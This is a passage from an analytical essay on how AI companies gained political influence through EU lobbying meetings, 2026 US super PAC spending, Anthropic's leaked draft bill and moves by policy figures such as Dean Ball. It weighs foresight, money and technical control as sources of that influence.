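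All these critics' arguments depend on powerful AI being a prominent subject, and its prominence varies by setting. Company heads talk about AGI to investors and on stage at Davos. The people who vote on laws and sign declarations mention it much less, as the counts of legislators and the Delhi text showed. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) measures prominence by research funding, noting that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That is a lot for one research field, but it mostly paid for people to study models, few of whom were meeting ministers.

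### People who warn and oppose the companies

O'Sullivan's description of the loudest prophets of superintelligence as the people building it no longer fit well by late 2026. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, Yoshua Bengio was running a nonprofit, and Jacob Coxon had given up a job at Anthropic. Bernie Sanders wanted prison sentences for people who build superintelligence, while the heads of the leading companies hadn't signed the 2025 call for a ban.

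AI Now answers that people can oppose the companies and still help them. It argues that warnings make AI look more powerful than it is, which attracts investors and encourages governments to race against China. This could well happen, but AI Now doesn't measure it. The warnings also worked against the companies. By the autumn of 2026, legislators were citing the warnings in support of bills that would stop some of the companies' most important work.

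The companies have also fought rules aimed at extreme risks. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June 2025 that a software industry association had asked New York's legislators to withdraw the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans. Mulgan would call this a feint, and his account allows for hypocrisy. The lobbying is much harder to reconcile with the idea that companies want politicians to concentrate on extreme risks because the resulting rules would be harmless, since nobody would spend money opposing harmless rules.

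Even a proven motive wouldn't settle whether a forecast is true. A roofer who recommends a new roof wants the work, which is a reason to get a second opinion, but the recommendation may still be right. Governments can get second opinions on AI from independent testers and the International AI Safety Report, and they should seek them just as much when a company says its models are under control.

### Who got meetings in Brussels

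The European Union's AI Act is a useful case because officials had to disclose many of their meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted them in *Byte by byte* (2023). Its figures, which Segerie cited, show that 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior-level meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, including ten with Google.

Most of the Commission's meetings across all subjects were with business. Euronews (2025) reported that nearly 37 percent were with companies and almost 30 percent with trade and business associations. The periods and methods differ, so the comparison is rough.

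| Meetings | Share with business |
|---|---|
| Commission, on AI, 2023 | 87% |
| Commission, on all subjects, as reported in 2025 | About 67% |
| Members of the European Parliament, on AI, 2023 | 67% |
| Members of the European Parliament, on AI, 2019–2022 | 56% |

Business's share of the Commission's meetings on AI was therefore perhaps 20 percentage points higher than its usual share of meetings. Its share in Parliament rose after members proposed in March 2023 to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year.

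The companies used these meetings to argue for weaker rules on foundation models, which people can adapt for many purposes. Microsoft told the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". It also wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that weren't on the market. That exemption would have covered models used only inside a company, where AI research is most likely to become automated. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply, then took it back.

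The companies won substantial concessions. Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory later wrote in *Coded for Privileged Access* that negotiators severely weakened most of the binding obligations on such AI that December. The companies had help from the French government, which hoped the French start-up Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI.

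But in the documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, the companies argued that most uses of their models were low-risk and that the rules would be burdensome, not that AGI was near. The episode is strong evidence that AI companies have influence and fairly good evidence that they don't get it by talking about superintelligence. Their products may have helped more than such talk. OpenAI regularly demonstrated ChatGPT at its lobbying meetings, which no civil society group could do.

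### AI money in the 2026 elections

In the United States, AI companies and their investors also paid for election campaigns through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), these groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Most of the large donors belonged to one of two camps.

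Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a large venture capital firm, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The table below combines Stan's figures with those in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

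| Race | What the AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
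| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |

Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act remained law. Bores told The Intercept that he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

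Both camps did badly in the general election. Most of the Republicans they had backed in the closest races lost, in a year when Democrats did well everywhere. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night. White's headline total of $250 million includes far more money from the cryptocurrency industry than from AI groups, so it is a poor measure of AI spending. In the competitive races White lists, about $7 million of AI money went to losing campaigns and about $2 million to winning ones, excluding North Carolina, where AI groups spent on both sides.

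The money may still have bought influence. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, which White explains donors do to buy or reward loyalty from people who will be in Congress anyway. Nobody can measure that loyalty until the new Congress votes, though Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

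The elections also complicate the claim that talk of powerful AI benefits "the companies", because the companies were funding campaigns for opposite policies. But the elections support the claim in another way, because the best-funded campaign for stronger safeguards depended heavily on one of the companies it wanted to regulate.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic also wrote its own AI bill and had been circulating it confidentially in Congress when Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Under the bill, outside evaluators of AI models wouldn't have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

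Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic admitted the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

This is a strong example for the critics. A company that constantly warns about powerful AI had privately drafted rules for itself, and legislators were reading them. But the draft hadn't prevailed by early December. The three leading proposals in Congress would all let a regulator block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

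Companies can also publish ideas that they don't expect anyone to adopt. In April, OpenAI proposed tax reform and a four-day working week to prepare for AI's effects on the economy. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* observed that company heads can propose such plans and, when no one adopts them, still claim they gave a warning. It also noted that attempts to override state AI laws had repeatedly failed, even with allies in the White House.

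### Dean Ball's route to OpenAI

Ball is the clearest example of someone who gained influence after taking powerful AI seriously. After drafting the AI Action Plan, he became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. In June 2026 he announced he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team on policy for the most advanced AI.

In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ball explains that he wrote the Action Plan for the officials of 2025 and also for those same officials a little later, once they had become more convinced that AGI was coming. He hoped they would then reread the plan and see it differently. The plan never mentions AGI, so a reader who searched it for the term would conclude that powerful AI had no effect on it. That would be partly wrong, because Ball had AGI in mind when he drafted it.

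His reasons for joining OpenAI have more to do with technical control than with foresight. He sees the leading AI companies as a new center of political and economic power, and he decided he couldn't understand them properly from outside. He expects companies to make the most important decisions before they release a model, when they use it internally or let it help build its successor, so rules that apply only on release would come too late. He says he can still publish his own views, and his team is separate from OpenAI's lobbyists.

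Ben Buchanan made a similar move. He worked on AI policy and chip exports in Biden's White House, and Transformer reported in June 2025 that he was advising Anthropic. Both men had expected powerful AI early, held government posts, and ended up working with AI companies. Their careers fit AI Now's worry that expertise collects around the companies that build the models, though two cases are too few to show a trend.

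### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

Jason Green-Lowe also had foresight, but his organization, the Center for AI Policy, closed after running out of money in the spring of 2025. It had asked Congress for a licensing system for advanced AI. In his last appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that traditional donors would not fund the center.

A former staff member gave a fuller account that September in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*. The organization had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Two members of its founding team had left early over disagreements about direction. People who knew the funders told the writer that these failures mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

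The writer still thinks funders set their standards too high. Some feared that a clumsy group would make AI safety a partisan issue, and others feared that it would use up the little time congressional staff had for the subject. Green-Lowe had estimated that the average staffer could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI.

Green-Lowe also estimated that AI governance in the United States had three full-time researchers for every advocate. The former staff member thinks five to one is more realistic, and says that advocacy gets less than 3 percent of AI safety funding. These estimates come from people who wanted more money for advocacy. If they are roughly right, the people most worried about powerful AI chose to spend most of their effort on papers that a staffer with half an hour a year would never read. Their lack of influence would then be partly due to their own choices, and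 not only to closed-minded officials.

One reason for that decision was that research is less likely to backfire. Another was that American donors can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby. Campaigners for stronger safeguards did find large sums a year later, when Public First spent about $15 million on Bores, but much of Public First's money came from Anthropic.

### Foresight, money or technical control

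| Who | What they gained | What explains it best |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of the leading AI companies | A session with G7 leaders and a voluntary accord with the White House | Technical control |
| Large technology companies in Brussels | Most senior meetings on AI, and weaker rules | Money, helped by technical control |
| Leading the Future | Allies in safe seats, but no law overriding the states | Money |
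| Dean Ball | The drafting of the Action Plan, then a senior post at OpenAI | Foresight, with politics the White House could accept |
| Center for AI Policy | Hundreds of meetings and three accepted edits, but no law | Foresight without money |
| Civil society and academics in Brussels | 13 of 97 senior meetings on AI | Little money and no technical control |

Foresight alone brought the least influence. Green-Lowe and Anthropic's founders held similar views about where AI was heading, but only Anthropic had a model that governments needed to understand. Ball had no model either, but he gained more influence than Green-Lowe, probably because he opposed the strictest regulation and suited a Republican administration. His foresight helped once he had the job, since he knew what to put in the plan.

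Money explains which groups could keep lobbying. It helped them get meetings and stay in operation more reliably than it helped them pass laws or win elections. Leading the Future finished the campaign with about a fifth of its original money left and had not secured a national law.

AI companies got their most important access, meetings with G7 leaders and the White House, because they had the models. Under Trump, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and in June the government made it suspend two models. If talking about AGI were the source of influence, Anthropic should have done better than its rivals. Officials still wanted what it had built, though. According to the Cognitive Revolution interview, the National Security Agency kept its contract with Anthropic and reportedly respected the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

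The critics are therefore right that AI companies have gained influence, but they overrate how much talk of superintelligence contributed. Its clearest effect was probably to help the companies raise money, some of which they spent on lobbyists and campaigns. A government that stopped discussing powerful AI would still depend on the companies for knowledge of their models. For example, Mulgan notes that the first warnings about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came from Amazon, not from any of the public institutes that governments had set up to test AI.
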